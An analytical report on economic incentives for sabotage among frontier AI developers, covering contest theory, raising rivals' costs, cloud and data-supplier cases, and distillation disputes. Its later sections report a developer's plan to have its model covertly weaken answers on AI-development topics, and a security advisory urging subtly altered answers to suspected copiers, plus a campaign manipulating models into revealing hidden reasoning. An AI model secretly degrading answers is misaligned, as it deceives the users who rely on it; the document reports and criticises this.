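AI looks more like Threadless than judo, though with far fewer contestants. Suppose three leading developers each have a 30% chance of winning and ten followers have 1% each. A leader that removes another leader raises its own chance by about 13 percentage points, but removing a follower adds only 0.3. A follower that removes a leader gains 0.4 points. If all the developers had equal chances, removing one would add 17 points in a field of three and 0.6 in a field of thirteen. The leaders therefore have nearly as much reason to attack each other as if the followers did not exist. Konrad's result implies protection for a leading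 developer only if many of its rivals have a serious chance of winning.

### What sabotage does to the strongest

If every contestant attacks its most dangerous rival, the strongest loses much of its advantage. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, modeled this effect among three or more contestants who know each other well enough to tell who is dangerous. If A is more likely to win than B, anyone sabotaging both can do better, with no extra effort, by shifting a little sabotage from B to A. This remains true until A and B have equal chances. In the simplest version of the model, all the contestants end up equally likely to win, however much they differ in ability.

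The strongest contestant may then be worse off than the weakest, because it spends more on productive effort but wins no more often. Münster shows that with many ordinary cost curves, the most able contestant may prefer not to compete, in which case someone less able is certain to win.

Sabotage can make all contestants' chances equal only if the contestants are not too different. In Münster's worked example, strong and weak contestants differ only in how much effort and sabotage cost them. With two strong contestants and one weak one, the weak one's costs can be at most 2.5 times those of the strong ones. With three strong and seven weak, his formula gives a limit of about 1.4 times. Beyond the limit, nobody attacks the weak contestants, and the strong ones keep some of their advantage. The gap between frontier developers and most of their followers is surely wider than this, so the model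 predicts that sabotage would be aimed at the leaders but would not bring them down to the followers' level.

Chen's model differs from Münster's in how attacks on the same victim combine. Münster assumes that each unit of sabotage does the same harm regardless of what other rivals do. In Chen's model, each further attack on the same victim does less harm, and the contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer the most. Münster's assumption suits delays that add up, such as several late chip deliveries. Chen's is better for an attack that ruins a whole training run, since a second saboteur cannot ruin it again.

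Münster finds that contestants who are easier to harm also attract more sabotage and win less often. He compares this with research on workplace bullying, where some victims are unusually hard-working and others unusually vulnerable. A developer that rents its computers from competitors is probably easier to harm than an equally strong one that owns them. Amegashie describes a model by Oliver Gürtler of contests between teams, in which each team attacks only the other's weakest members because a small change in their work affects the team's output most. A saboteur might likewise choose the rival with the best model but attack whichever input holds that rival back most, perhaps its data or its supply of chips.

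*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) provides some evidence against the idea that sabotage drives away the best competitors. After rivals marked them down, less skilled designers on Threadless became less likely to enter again, but highly skilled ones became more likely to. The researchers suggest that good designers found the fierce competition engaging. Skilled designers were also lenient toward people who posed no threat to them, which fits the prediction that followers have little to fear. Unlike hobbyists, a developer that has already spent billions on data centers has reasons to continue besides enjoying the competition.

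How evenly matched the contestants are may matter more than which is strongest. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues analyze a two-player contest in which sabotage can be heavier when the players are similar, and the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more of it. Horse racing offers a test, because in handicap races the better horses carry extra weight to even out the chances. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury studied 9,646 British races from 2010. That year there were 2,564 alleged cases of interference, such as one horse knocking into another, and 847 guilty verdicts. According to Amegashie, they found interference substantially more likely in handicap races than in others. This agrees with the two-developer model, where an extra month matters most when the developers are level, although a tightly bunched field may also produce more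 accidental collisions.

Fast following keeps AI developers close together, roughly as handicap weights do for racehorses, which makes a short delay more likely to change who is ahead. But it also reduces what the leader earns, so it could increase or decrease sabotage overall.

### Who is ahead, and who can see it

AI developers compete over many releases, and they can see who is ahead along the way. Gürtler and Münster (2009), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, model this with three players and two rounds. In each round a player can move one step forward for free, and can pay a small sum to push one rival one step back. Everyone sees the positions after the first round. Whoever is furthest ahead after the second round wins, with a random draw if players tie. The model often has more than one stable outcome, but these are the ones that Gürtler and Münster emphasize:

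| Positions before the last round | Who attacks whom | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| All three level | Each player attacks a different rival | One third each |
| One leader, one step ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader | Leader none, rivals one half each |
| Two level leaders, one step ahead of a follower | The leaders attack each other, and the follower attacks one of them at random | Leaders one quarter each, follower one half |
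| One leader, two steps ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader, who attacks one of them at random | Leader one half, rivals one quarter each |
| One leader, three or more steps ahead | Nobody attacks | Leader certain to win |

A narrow lead is the worst position. A player one step ahead moves forward one step, but its two rivals push it back two, and it finishes behind both. If all three start level, they may therefore stand still in the first round, even though moving is free. In another equilibrium, all three move forward, but Gürtler and Münster find it less plausible because whoever is ahead is the obvious target.

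AI developers clearly keep advancing. One reason is that a developer that leads today earns revenue today and may use its lead to raise money, whereas the model awards a single prize at the end. The prediction about targets is more useful. A developer slightly ahead of several others should expect attacks, while one too far ahead to catch should not. If developers believe that leads grow, they have reason to attack a leader before its lead becomes too large to overcome.

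Early in a race, leaders may instead attack a player who is behind. When two players start one step ahead of a third, Gürtler and Münster find an equilibrium in which the two leaders direct most of their first-round sabotage at the follower to put it out of the race, because it could otherwise enter the last round in the best position of the three. Amegashie and Marco Runkel reach a related result for knockout contests where players can harm only possible future opponents. The most able player may be the only one to do so, because it has the most to gain from reaching the next stage. A leading developer might similarly attack a promising newcomer years before the two compete for the same customers. Whether leaders or newcomers are more likely to be attacked therefore depends partly on how near the developers think the end of the race is.

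Rivals can target the leader only if they know who it is. Ishida (2006), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, considers two workers who do not know each other's ability at first but see each other's output after one period. A weak worker who discovers a much stronger opponent does better by sabotaging than by working. The strong worker foresees this and has a reason to hold back early to look weaker. Under Ishida's assumptions, no way of dividing the prize money between the two periods gets everyone to work fully in both.

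Publishing interim rankings can therefore encourage sabotage. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) shows that concealing contestants' interim performance can solve the problem, and reports supporting experimental evidence. Rankings may cause harm even when no money depends on them. Gary Charness and colleagues paid people a fixed wage for a task. People worked harder when told their rank, but much of the benefit disappeared when they could also pay to damage each other's results.

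The evidence on sequence is mixed. In theory, a team that leads after the first stage of a two-stage contest might use sabotage to protect its lead, but *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for this in data on professional teams. This finding concerns whether leaders commit sabotage, and does not settle whether they are more often its victims.

AI developers publish test scores when they release a model, and independent groups compare the results. Customers need this information, so a developer that hid its progress would lose sales. But every rival can also use the scores to choose which developer to attack. The scores can mislead rivals, because public rankings compare only released models. A developer that could afford to wait for the revenue could keep a stronger model for its own research and let a competitor take first place, where it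 would be exposed to attack.

### More than one prize

Most of these models reward only the winner. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, give three contestants separate prizes for first, second and third place. If second and third place pay the same, only winning matters, and each contestant attacks the stronger of its two rivals. If first and second place pay the same and third pays less, a contestant only has to avoid coming last. Under common assumptions about luck, it does best to attack the weaker rival, because that rival is easier to keep in last place. The strongest contestant therefore escapes much of the sabotage and is more likely to win. When all three prizes differ, the target depends on the gaps between them and on how luck is distributed.

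The likely target among AI developers could depend on where the largest drop in reward falls. If it falls between the leading group and the followers, a developer near the bottom of the leading group has more to fear from the strongest follower than from the leader, so that follower would be its best target. If developers instead expect one company to win nearly everything, the leader is the natural target. Public revenue figures can show where the largest drop is today, but a saboteur would act on where it expects the drop to be when the harm takes effect.

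### Rivals who cooperate or trade

In all these models, contestants act separately. Among five equal developers, removing one is worth 5 points to each of the other four, or 20 points together. If the four pooled their resources, they could justify using four times as much on an attack as one acting alone, which would undo much of the protection that Konrad found in having many contestants. They might not need an agreement, since Gürtler and Münster point out that choosing a target is partly a matter of coordination. When two rivals trail a leader by two steps, for example, an attack by one is pointless unless the other joins in, and a public ranking gives both the same target. But the models do not cover which developers would form a coalition, or how its members would stop each other from benefiting without contributing or from revealing the plan.

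The models also leave out trade between rivals. Their contestants earn money only from prizes, whereas some of Anthropic's competitors are also its suppliers, customers and shareholders. Suppose one of four equal developers sells computing power to another. Removing that customer from the race would raise the supplier's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, worth $8 billion at a prize spread of $100 billion. If the supplier would otherwise have earned $10 billion in profit from the customer, the attack would lose money even if it cost nothing to carry out and nobody found out. Any fall in the value of the supplier's shares in the customer would add to the loss.

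## When a supplier gains by raising a rival's costs

A supplier that harms a customer it competes with loses some of that customer's orders but may win some of the customer's own buyers. Tournament theory leaves out both effects. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, where a company gains by making what a competitor needs more expensive, scarcer or worse. Chowdhury and Gürtler connect the idea with sabotage in contests. The two differ mainly in the reward, since a company that raises a rival's costs can profit from ordinary sales even if there is no prize for coming first.

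### Making a rival's inputs dearer

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the basic theory, using a market in which one large company competes with many small ones. Suppose the large company does something that raises the small companies' cost of making another unit by $3 and its own average cost by $1. The small companies produce less, and the market price rises. If the price rises by $2, the large company earns $1 more on each unit. The strategy is profitable whenever the price, with the large company's output unchanged, rises by more than its average cost. That is most likely when customers can't easily do without the product and the small companies' costs rise much more than the large company's.

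In the Pennington case, for example, a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The producer had to pay the higher wages too, but they hurt its small competitors more because those companies relied less on machinery.

Raising a rival's costs is much easier to make profitable than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a rival out. A company that uses predatory pricing loses money first and can only hope to earn it back later. If it is larger than its rival, it also loses money faster, because it sells more units at the low price. A rival whose costs go up cuts its output immediately, so the other company can raise its price or sell more without a period of losses, even if the rival stays in the market.

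*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) adds that companies which make part of an input themselves have an advantage when its price rises. If a company makes half of what it needs, a $10 price increase raises its average cost per unit of the input by $5, compared with $10 for a rival that buys everything. Google designs its own AI chips, so it would probably suffer less than most competitors if Nvidia's chips became more expensive.

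These models assume that rivals are small and take the market price as given, and they leave out any response by the victims. Frontier developers are few and large, and some supply each other, so a victim may be able to retaliate.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

*The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) studies a company that is the only source of an input and also competes with the companies that buy it. Before its breakup in 1984, for example, AT&T dominated local telephone lines, and MCI had to buy access to them to compete with AT&T in long-distance calls. Such a supplier can harm the rivals that buy from it without changing its price, by giving them poor connections or handling their orders slowly.

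An example with invented figures, based on Economides's formulas, shows why a supplier might raise a rival's costs. The supplier and one rival sell the same product, and each decides how many units to sell. The retail price is $20 minus the total number of units they sell. The rival pays the supplier $4 per unit for an input, and there are no other costs. The supplier then makes the input worse, which raises the rival's costs but brings the supplier no direct revenue.

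| Cost added to each of the rival's units | Supplier's sales | Rival's sales | Retail price | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | 4 | $8 | $80 |
| $3 | 9 | 2 | $9 | $89 |
| $6 | 10 | 0 | $10 | $100 |

When the added cost goes from zero to $3, the rival buys two fewer inputs and the supplier loses $8. But the supplier also sells one more unit of its own product for $9 and gets $1 more for each of the eight it was already selling, for a net gain of $9. Economides proved that under fairly general conditions, the supplier gains from every further increase until the rival leaves the market, whatever the wholesale price. In his model, the rival has no other source for the input, and degrading the input costs the supplier nothing except the lost orders.

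A supplier that can set its wholesale price freely earns more by raising the price by $3 than by making the input $3 worse. The rival is in the same position either way, but the supplier collects $3 more on each of the two inputs the rival still buys, so its profit is $95 instead of $89. This helps explain why, in the model in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage* (Beard, Kaserman and Mayo, 2001), a supplier has an incentive to sabotage a rival's input only when regulation holds the wholesale price down. Economides keeps the wholesale price fixed throughout, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

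Nobody regulates what AI developers pay for computing power or for access to a competitor's model, but a long contract at a fixed price constrains the supplier much as regulation would. A public price list does too, because the supplier can't charge one rival more without charging everyone more or being seen to discriminate.

Whether sabotage is profitable also depends on the kind of harm. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, found that raising a rival's costs is typically profitable, whether companies compete by choosing how much to sell or by setting prices. Making the rival's product less attractive is often profitable when companies compete on quantity, but not when they compete on price. The likely reason is that a rival with higher costs raises its price, while a rival with a worse product cuts its price to keep its customers, and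 the supplier then has to cut its own. Slow machines would mainly raise a developer's costs, while bad training data would mainly make its model worse and might lead both companies to cut prices. When chips are scarce, though, the number of chips a developer has largely determines how much it can sell, which is closer to competition on quantity, where both sorts of harm can be profitable.

Sappington cites two empirical studies, by David Reiffen and colleagues and by Paul Zimmerman, as evidence that suppliers have actually done this.

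### The supplier's profit test

A simple test shows roughly when degrading an input pays. For each sale that the rival loses, the supplier gives up its wholesale margin, the profit it made by selling the rival the input. It gains only if the lost customer comes to it rather than to someone else. The share of the rival's lost customers who do so is the diversion ratio. Degradation therefore pays if

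diversion ratio × supplier's margin on its own retail sale > wholesale margin

Suppose the wholesale margin is $4 and the supplier makes $10 on each of its own retail sales. At a diversion ratio of 0.3, the supplier gives up $4 on each sale the rival loses and gains an average of $3, so degradation loses money. At 0.5, the average gain is $5, so degradation is profitable. The break-even ratio is 4/10, or 0.4.

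The $10 must be everything the supplier earns on its own sale, including the profit on the input. *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* (Pittman, 2021) in effect splits it into $4 and $6, and gets the same break-even point from 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. If the supplier earned $10 on top of the $4, the break-even point would be 4/14, or about 0.29, and degradation would already be profitable at 0.3.

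Market shares give a first estimate of the diversion ratio. If four developers have equal shares and one loses a customer, each of the others has a one-in-three chance of getting that customer, which is below 0.4. Evidence of what customers did when they had to choose is better. When the cable company Comcast sought control of NBC Universal's programs in 2010, US officials used an earlier dispute, in which viewers had lost some programs, to estimate how many would switch to Comcast if its competitors no longer had NBC's. According to Pittman, they concluded that withholding the programs could be profitable, and approved the deal with conditions. The Justice Department later used similar reasoning against AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, but did not convince the judge.

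The test overstates the supplier's gain if the victim can buy elsewhere. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) points out that fewer of the victim's sales then shift to the supplier. Suppose a rival cancels orders for ten units but replaces six of them from another source, so it loses only four sales. Even if half of those go to the supplier, the supplier gains $20 from the two sales and loses $40 in wholesale profit. A high wholesale margin can therefore be misleading, because it raises the supplier's loss on each canceled order but may also be a sign that the customer has no other supplier.

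However, the test ignores any rise in the retail price. In the first step of the earlier table, the rival lost two sales and the supplier gained one, so the diversion ratio was 0.5. The margins were $4 and $8, so by this test the supplier would have broken even. Its entire $9 gain came from the higher price.

### What rank and regulation change

A regulated wholesale price makes degradation more attractive because the supplier gives up less on each wholesale sale it loses. If a regulator cuts the wholesale margin from $4 to $1 and the retail margin stays at $10, the break-even diversion ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.1. At a diversion ratio of 0.3, degradation that used to lose money is now profitable.

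A prize for rank adds something to the other side. Suppose that slower machines would cost a rival two billion sales, with the original margins and a diversion ratio of 0.3. The supplier loses $8 billion in wholesale profit and gains $6 billion in retail profit. If the slowdown also delays the rival's next model by a month, and the two are level in a race for a $100 billion prize spread, the delay was worth about $10 billion in the earlier example, so the supplier comes out $8 billion ahead. With a prize spread of $12 billion, the same delay is worth only $1.2 billion, and degradation still loses money. (The prize here must not include the sales already counted, or the same customers appear twice.)

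Unlike the retail gain, the gain in rank doesn't depend on where the rival's customers go. Even if they all chose a third company, the supplier would still be ahead of the rival it had delayed.

### OpenAI and memory chips

A company can also raise the price of an input by buying a great deal of it. Salop and Scheffman call this overbuying, and in one of their examples a company buys an input it cannot use at all. Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that the US government accused the aluminum producer Alcoa of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a cruder allegation, that Alcoa made contracts barring electric utilities from supplying its rivals. Alcoa didn't buy any electricity from those utilities, so it is hard to see a purpose other than keeping power from rivals.

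In October 2025 the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory chips for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. The target was 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, or about 40% of world production of this type of memory, according to press estimates. Memory prices rose steeply in the following months, which raised the cost of data centers for OpenAI's competitors, as well as the cost of phones and computers.

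This is evidence only that OpenAI had an opportunity to raise its rivals' costs. OpenAI was planning enormous data centers, and a company that expects a shortage has good reason to reserve supplies early. Other developers were also buying heavily, so OpenAI was not the only cause of the price rise. A letter of intent also records only a plan to buy.

Under Salop and Scheffman's strictest benchmark, a company buys too much if it pays more for the last units than they add to the value of its output. Buying chips and leaving them in a warehouse would fail this test. Their weaker benchmark is whether the company buys more than it would if it ignored the effect on its rivals. This is hard to measure and doesn't necessarily show harm, because large buyers often purchase too little in order to keep prices down, so buying more can make the economy more efficient.

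If a developer were to deliberately buy more memory than it needed, its rivals' large number would protect them less than Konrad's argument suggests, because the higher market price would hurt all of them except those that had already secured their supplies.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which organized people to label data and write examples for post-training. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI research. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it said it had already been winding that work down.

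Scale could lose these customers without degrading anything, because a developer's orders for training data show what it wants its next model to do, and the customers had an obvious reason to keep that from Meta. Finding new suppliers probably took them some time. But other data companies were eager for the work, so there is little reason to think many of the developers' own users switched to Meta.

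Partial ownership makes the profit test easier to pass. Suppose an investor owns half of the supplier and all of a competing retail business, with the same margins as before. The investor bears only $2 of each $4 in lost wholesale profit. When a lost customer switches to its retail business, the investor earns the full $6 retail margin plus half of the $4 margin on the input. The break-even diversion ratio falls from 0.4 to 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. But the supplier's other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss and gain nothing, so they would object, and an investor with a non-voting stake could not overrule them.

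Meta's models had fallen behind, and it seems to have invested in Scale to get Wang, some of his staff and a reliable supply of data. When Scale lost its biggest customers, Meta's investment became worth less. No public evidence shows that Meta wanted to deprive competitors of Scale's service.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

The best evidence of a deliberate decision comes from a much smaller case involving Windsurf, which made a programming tool that let users choose among several companies' models, including Claude. In the spring of 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere, and some users needed their own Anthropic accounts to keep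 using Claude.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly explained the decision by saying that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

Later events suggest that Windsurf's expected owner mattered most. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, which regained access to Claude. Cognition's tools compete with Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code, so such competition was evidently not enough to make Anthropic refuse access. A shortage of computing power alone would not explain the timing either.

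So Anthropic intended to cut off Windsurf because a rival, OpenAI, was about to own it. The cut did not affect OpenAI's training, and intending it is not the same as intending to make OpenAI's model worse. Anthropic also refused openly to sell access, rather than secretly weakening Claude's answers, so the refusal was not sabotage under the definition used here. The short notice is harder to excuse because Windsurf had built its product around its existing access, but whether the short notice broke any promise depends on the contract.

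In this case, Anthropic could also gain in a way that the simple test leaves out. A customer who left Windsurf for Claude Code brought Anthropic a full retail margin, but one who moved to another programming tool that used Claude still brought it a wholesale margin. With the invented margins, if 30% of lost customers choose the supplier's own product and 40% choose other products that use its input, the supplier earns $3.00 plus $1.60 for each $4.00 it gives up. Degradation would then be profitable even though the diversion ratio is only 0.3.

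### Renting chips from a competitor

Cloud providers have the largest opportunity to raise rivals' costs. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi name Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all supply Anthropic, as the leading cloud providers. All three could give competing developers slower machines, later deliveries or worse technical support.

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, apply the theory of raising rivals' costs to a related service, running finished models for other companies' products. The supplier can vary response times, error rates and usage limits without changing its posted price. Outsiders can't easily see this, and the supplier can usually blame a lack of capacity or a safety measure, sometimes correctly. Its own product may also be faster just because it runs in the same data center as the model. Besanson and Celani suggest how to measure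 unexplained differences in service, as a basis for duties not to discriminate, but they don't document a case of deliberate degradation.

A cloud company that cuts off competitors may say it needs the chips for its own research. Slawson describes a case in which the company's own model then improves only slightly. This would be hard to judge, because the company might have hoped for more, or the research might have been a pretext.

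So far, there is public evidence that developers depend on the cloud companies, but none that these companies have deliberately degraded a competing developer's service. When a developer has to wait for chips, the usual explanation is that demand exceeds supply.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that regulators worry too much about these ties between cloud companies and AI developers. In his view, they mostly divide labor efficiently, since cloud companies are good at raising money and building data centers and developers are good at inventing. Without these ties, independent developers might be unable to enter the market. Most of these developers also deal with several cloud companies, which limits how much any one supplier can harm them.

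This account of why the ties exist is convincing, and the profit test supports much of it. A large wholesale margin and a stake in the developer both discourage the supplier from harming it. Suppose the supplier owns 10% of a rival that earns $6 on each retail sale. Each sale the rival loses then costs the supplier another 60 cents, and the break-even diversion ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.46.

But an arrangement can be efficient overall and still sometimes give the supplier reasons to behave badly. Having several suppliers helps a developer only if another has suitable chips free when the developer needs them, and in a shortage the wait may be months. Contracts can also remove the supplier's main reason for restraint, especially if they set minimum payments, as Anthropic's do with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer already buys no more than its minimum, slightly worse service costs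 the supplier no revenue until the customer can prove a serious breach or the contract ends. The wholesale margin at stake is then close to zero, so even a small diversion ratio passes the test. The supplier still risks losing the next contract and the business of other customers who hear about it, but those losses matter less if it expects the current race to decide who leads for good.

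## Weakened answers given to rivals who use a developer's model

Some customers who buy access to a developer's best model are building models of their own. They use the developer's model to write and check the code for their training runs, and a few train directly on its answers. The developer can refuse to serve these customers, openly give them a weaker model, or keep accepting their requests and quietly make the answers worse. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was doing the last of these for a narrow group of requests, and three months later US security agencies advised American developers to do something similar to suspected copiers.

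### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. Programs called classifiers check requests for sensitive subjects. If someone using Anthropic's app asks about certain cybersecurity topics, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

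Anthropic originally wrote in the card that Fable would give less useful answers to some requests about frontier AI development, without telling the user. This covered requests about building software for pre-training, spreading a training run over many machines, or designing AI chips. The methods Anthropic listed included changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic has since replaced this wording, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it at length.

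Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If each sent an average number of requests, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of its requests. They presumably send far more, so the real share was probably lower, but the affected requests were also the ones where a company training a model most needs a correct answer.

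Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that protests began within hours. On June 10 a spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the spokesperson said, and warned that users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifiers stop by mistake.

On June 11 Anthropic revised the card. Its apps now send requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Customers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model answer. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about whether models with the hidden limits behave as intended, which had been in a part of the card about a separate risk, that a misaligned Claude might itself undermine research at other AI developers. In the heading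 of another part, on the model's welfare, Anthropic still calls the hidden limits "competitive use safeguards", which sounds more commercial than the reason it gave for them.

Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the same division into two forms, with additional safeguards on the general form in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

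### Safety or competition?

Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried that Fable would speed up AI development as a whole and, in particular, help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also restrains the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

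Several of the critics Goldman quoted saw the measure as an attempt to hold back competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would get worse help.

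Howard's objection is hard for Anthropic to answer. If the danger is the overall pace of development, Anthropic's own research adds to it. Anthropic can reply that its safeguards are better than other developers', which may be true, but a company that decides which competitors are careful enough to deserve help is judging in its own favor. Anthropic also had money at stake, having confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before the release.

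Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even if they were oversensitive, and asked why it had not built a visible filter for AI research. The hidden limits looked to him more like a way to protect Anthropic's position than a safety measure, and he wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field.

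Anthropic's reversal supports Lambert's distinction. Within two days the company gave up the secrecy and kept the restriction, so it evidently thought a visible limit could serve its purpose. Secrecy has one practical advantage, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through. That may be why the spokesperson expected more false positives, since a filter that people can test has to catch more variations of a request.

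### Were the hidden limits sabotage?

The limits had to slow other developers to serve their purpose, whether that purpose was safety, as Anthropic argued, or competition. Motive isn't part of the definition of sabotage, so whether the limits count as sabotage depends on what they did to the people they affected.

Two of the four conditions are easy to settle. The limits did not make Fable better, and Anthropic spent engineering effort on them and lost goodwill and possibly sales. Any loss in sales was probably small. Under the supplier's profit test, a company that weakens its answers to 0.03% of its traffic needs only a small gain elsewhere to profit overall.

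Whether the limits lowered a rival's output depends on what that output is compared with. Suppose a developer asks Fable to check its training code, and the weakened model overlooks an error. The developer starts the run and loses two weeks of computing time. If Fable had openly refused, the developer would have asked another model or one of its own engineers, so it is worse off than if it had never used Claude. Causing this loss is sabotage even if the developer was breaking Anthropic's terms. If the weakened answers are merely unhelpful and the developer soon turns elsewhere, it loses a few hours and the harm is negligible. No public evidence shows that the limits damaged anyone's training run in the short time before Anthropic dropped them.

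Some of the affected users had not broken any rule. The terms forbid use for the purpose of developing a competing model, but a classifier reacts to the subject of a request. A university group that builds a small pre-training pipeline to study how models learn is hardly a competitor, and a company can design an AI chip without training a language model. These users were paying for Fable, which cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and had no reason to expect weakened answers.

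The limits would also have mainly affected developers and researchers without a frontier model, because OpenAI and Google can use their own models for this work. Such limits would do little to help a developer beat its closest rivals. They make more sense for a leader that wants to delay the followers, because a limit built into the model reaches all of them at once. But they also fit Anthropic's stated worry about developers with weaker safeguards, so the motive can't be inferred from which developers were affected.

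Anthropic published the policy, which a saboteur who wanted complete secrecy would not have done. But a user who had read the card still couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. Publishing the policy therefore gave every AI researcher a reason to doubt Fable's answers, including the great majority whom the limits never affected.

### The copying campaigns

Anthropic's safeguard against distillation in Fable had always switched to Opus 4.8 openly. Secretly altered answers nevertheless now have the most support as a response to distillation, because the people who receive them have usually broken a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates authorized from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same training technique, but adversarial distillation is done without the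 agreement of the original model's owner.

MiniMax ran the largest of the three Chinese campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, with over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. It targeted Claude's ability to write programs and use software tools. Anthropic traced the campaign through data attached to the requests and the computer systems that sent them, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

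In September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers withhold it because it can teach a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the activity began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked a central group of the accounts to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

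If the accusations are accurate, the copiers broke the terms of service, but it is less clear whether they also broke the law. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that a trade secret has to be secret, while anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The best argument that the copiers stole trade secrets is that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn. LawAI adds that the case would be different if copiers obtained full reasoning that a developer keeps private, and OpenAI now says something close to that happened.

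Lambert wrote in June that Anthropic had not disclosed enough about the copying for its claims to be fully believable. He had little sympathy for American developers if the Chinese companies were simply paying for answers and using them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points to an awkward parallel, since artists, authors and news organizations are suing the American developers for training on their work without permission.

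### The advisory of September 8, 2026

The US government has sided with the developers. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

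The agencies asked American developers to improve their detection of such campaigns and share what they learn with each other. They also recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copying, so that the copiers gain less from it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The agencies advised developers not to tell the suspects when they change the model's answers, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the measure as one for high-confidence cases, a stricter standard than suspicion.

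The agencies preferred altering answers to blocking because copiers spread their requests over many accounts, cloud companies and resellers, and their software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one. A blocked copier knows at once that it has to move, while one that receives slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and find out only after training on them, if at all.

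None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

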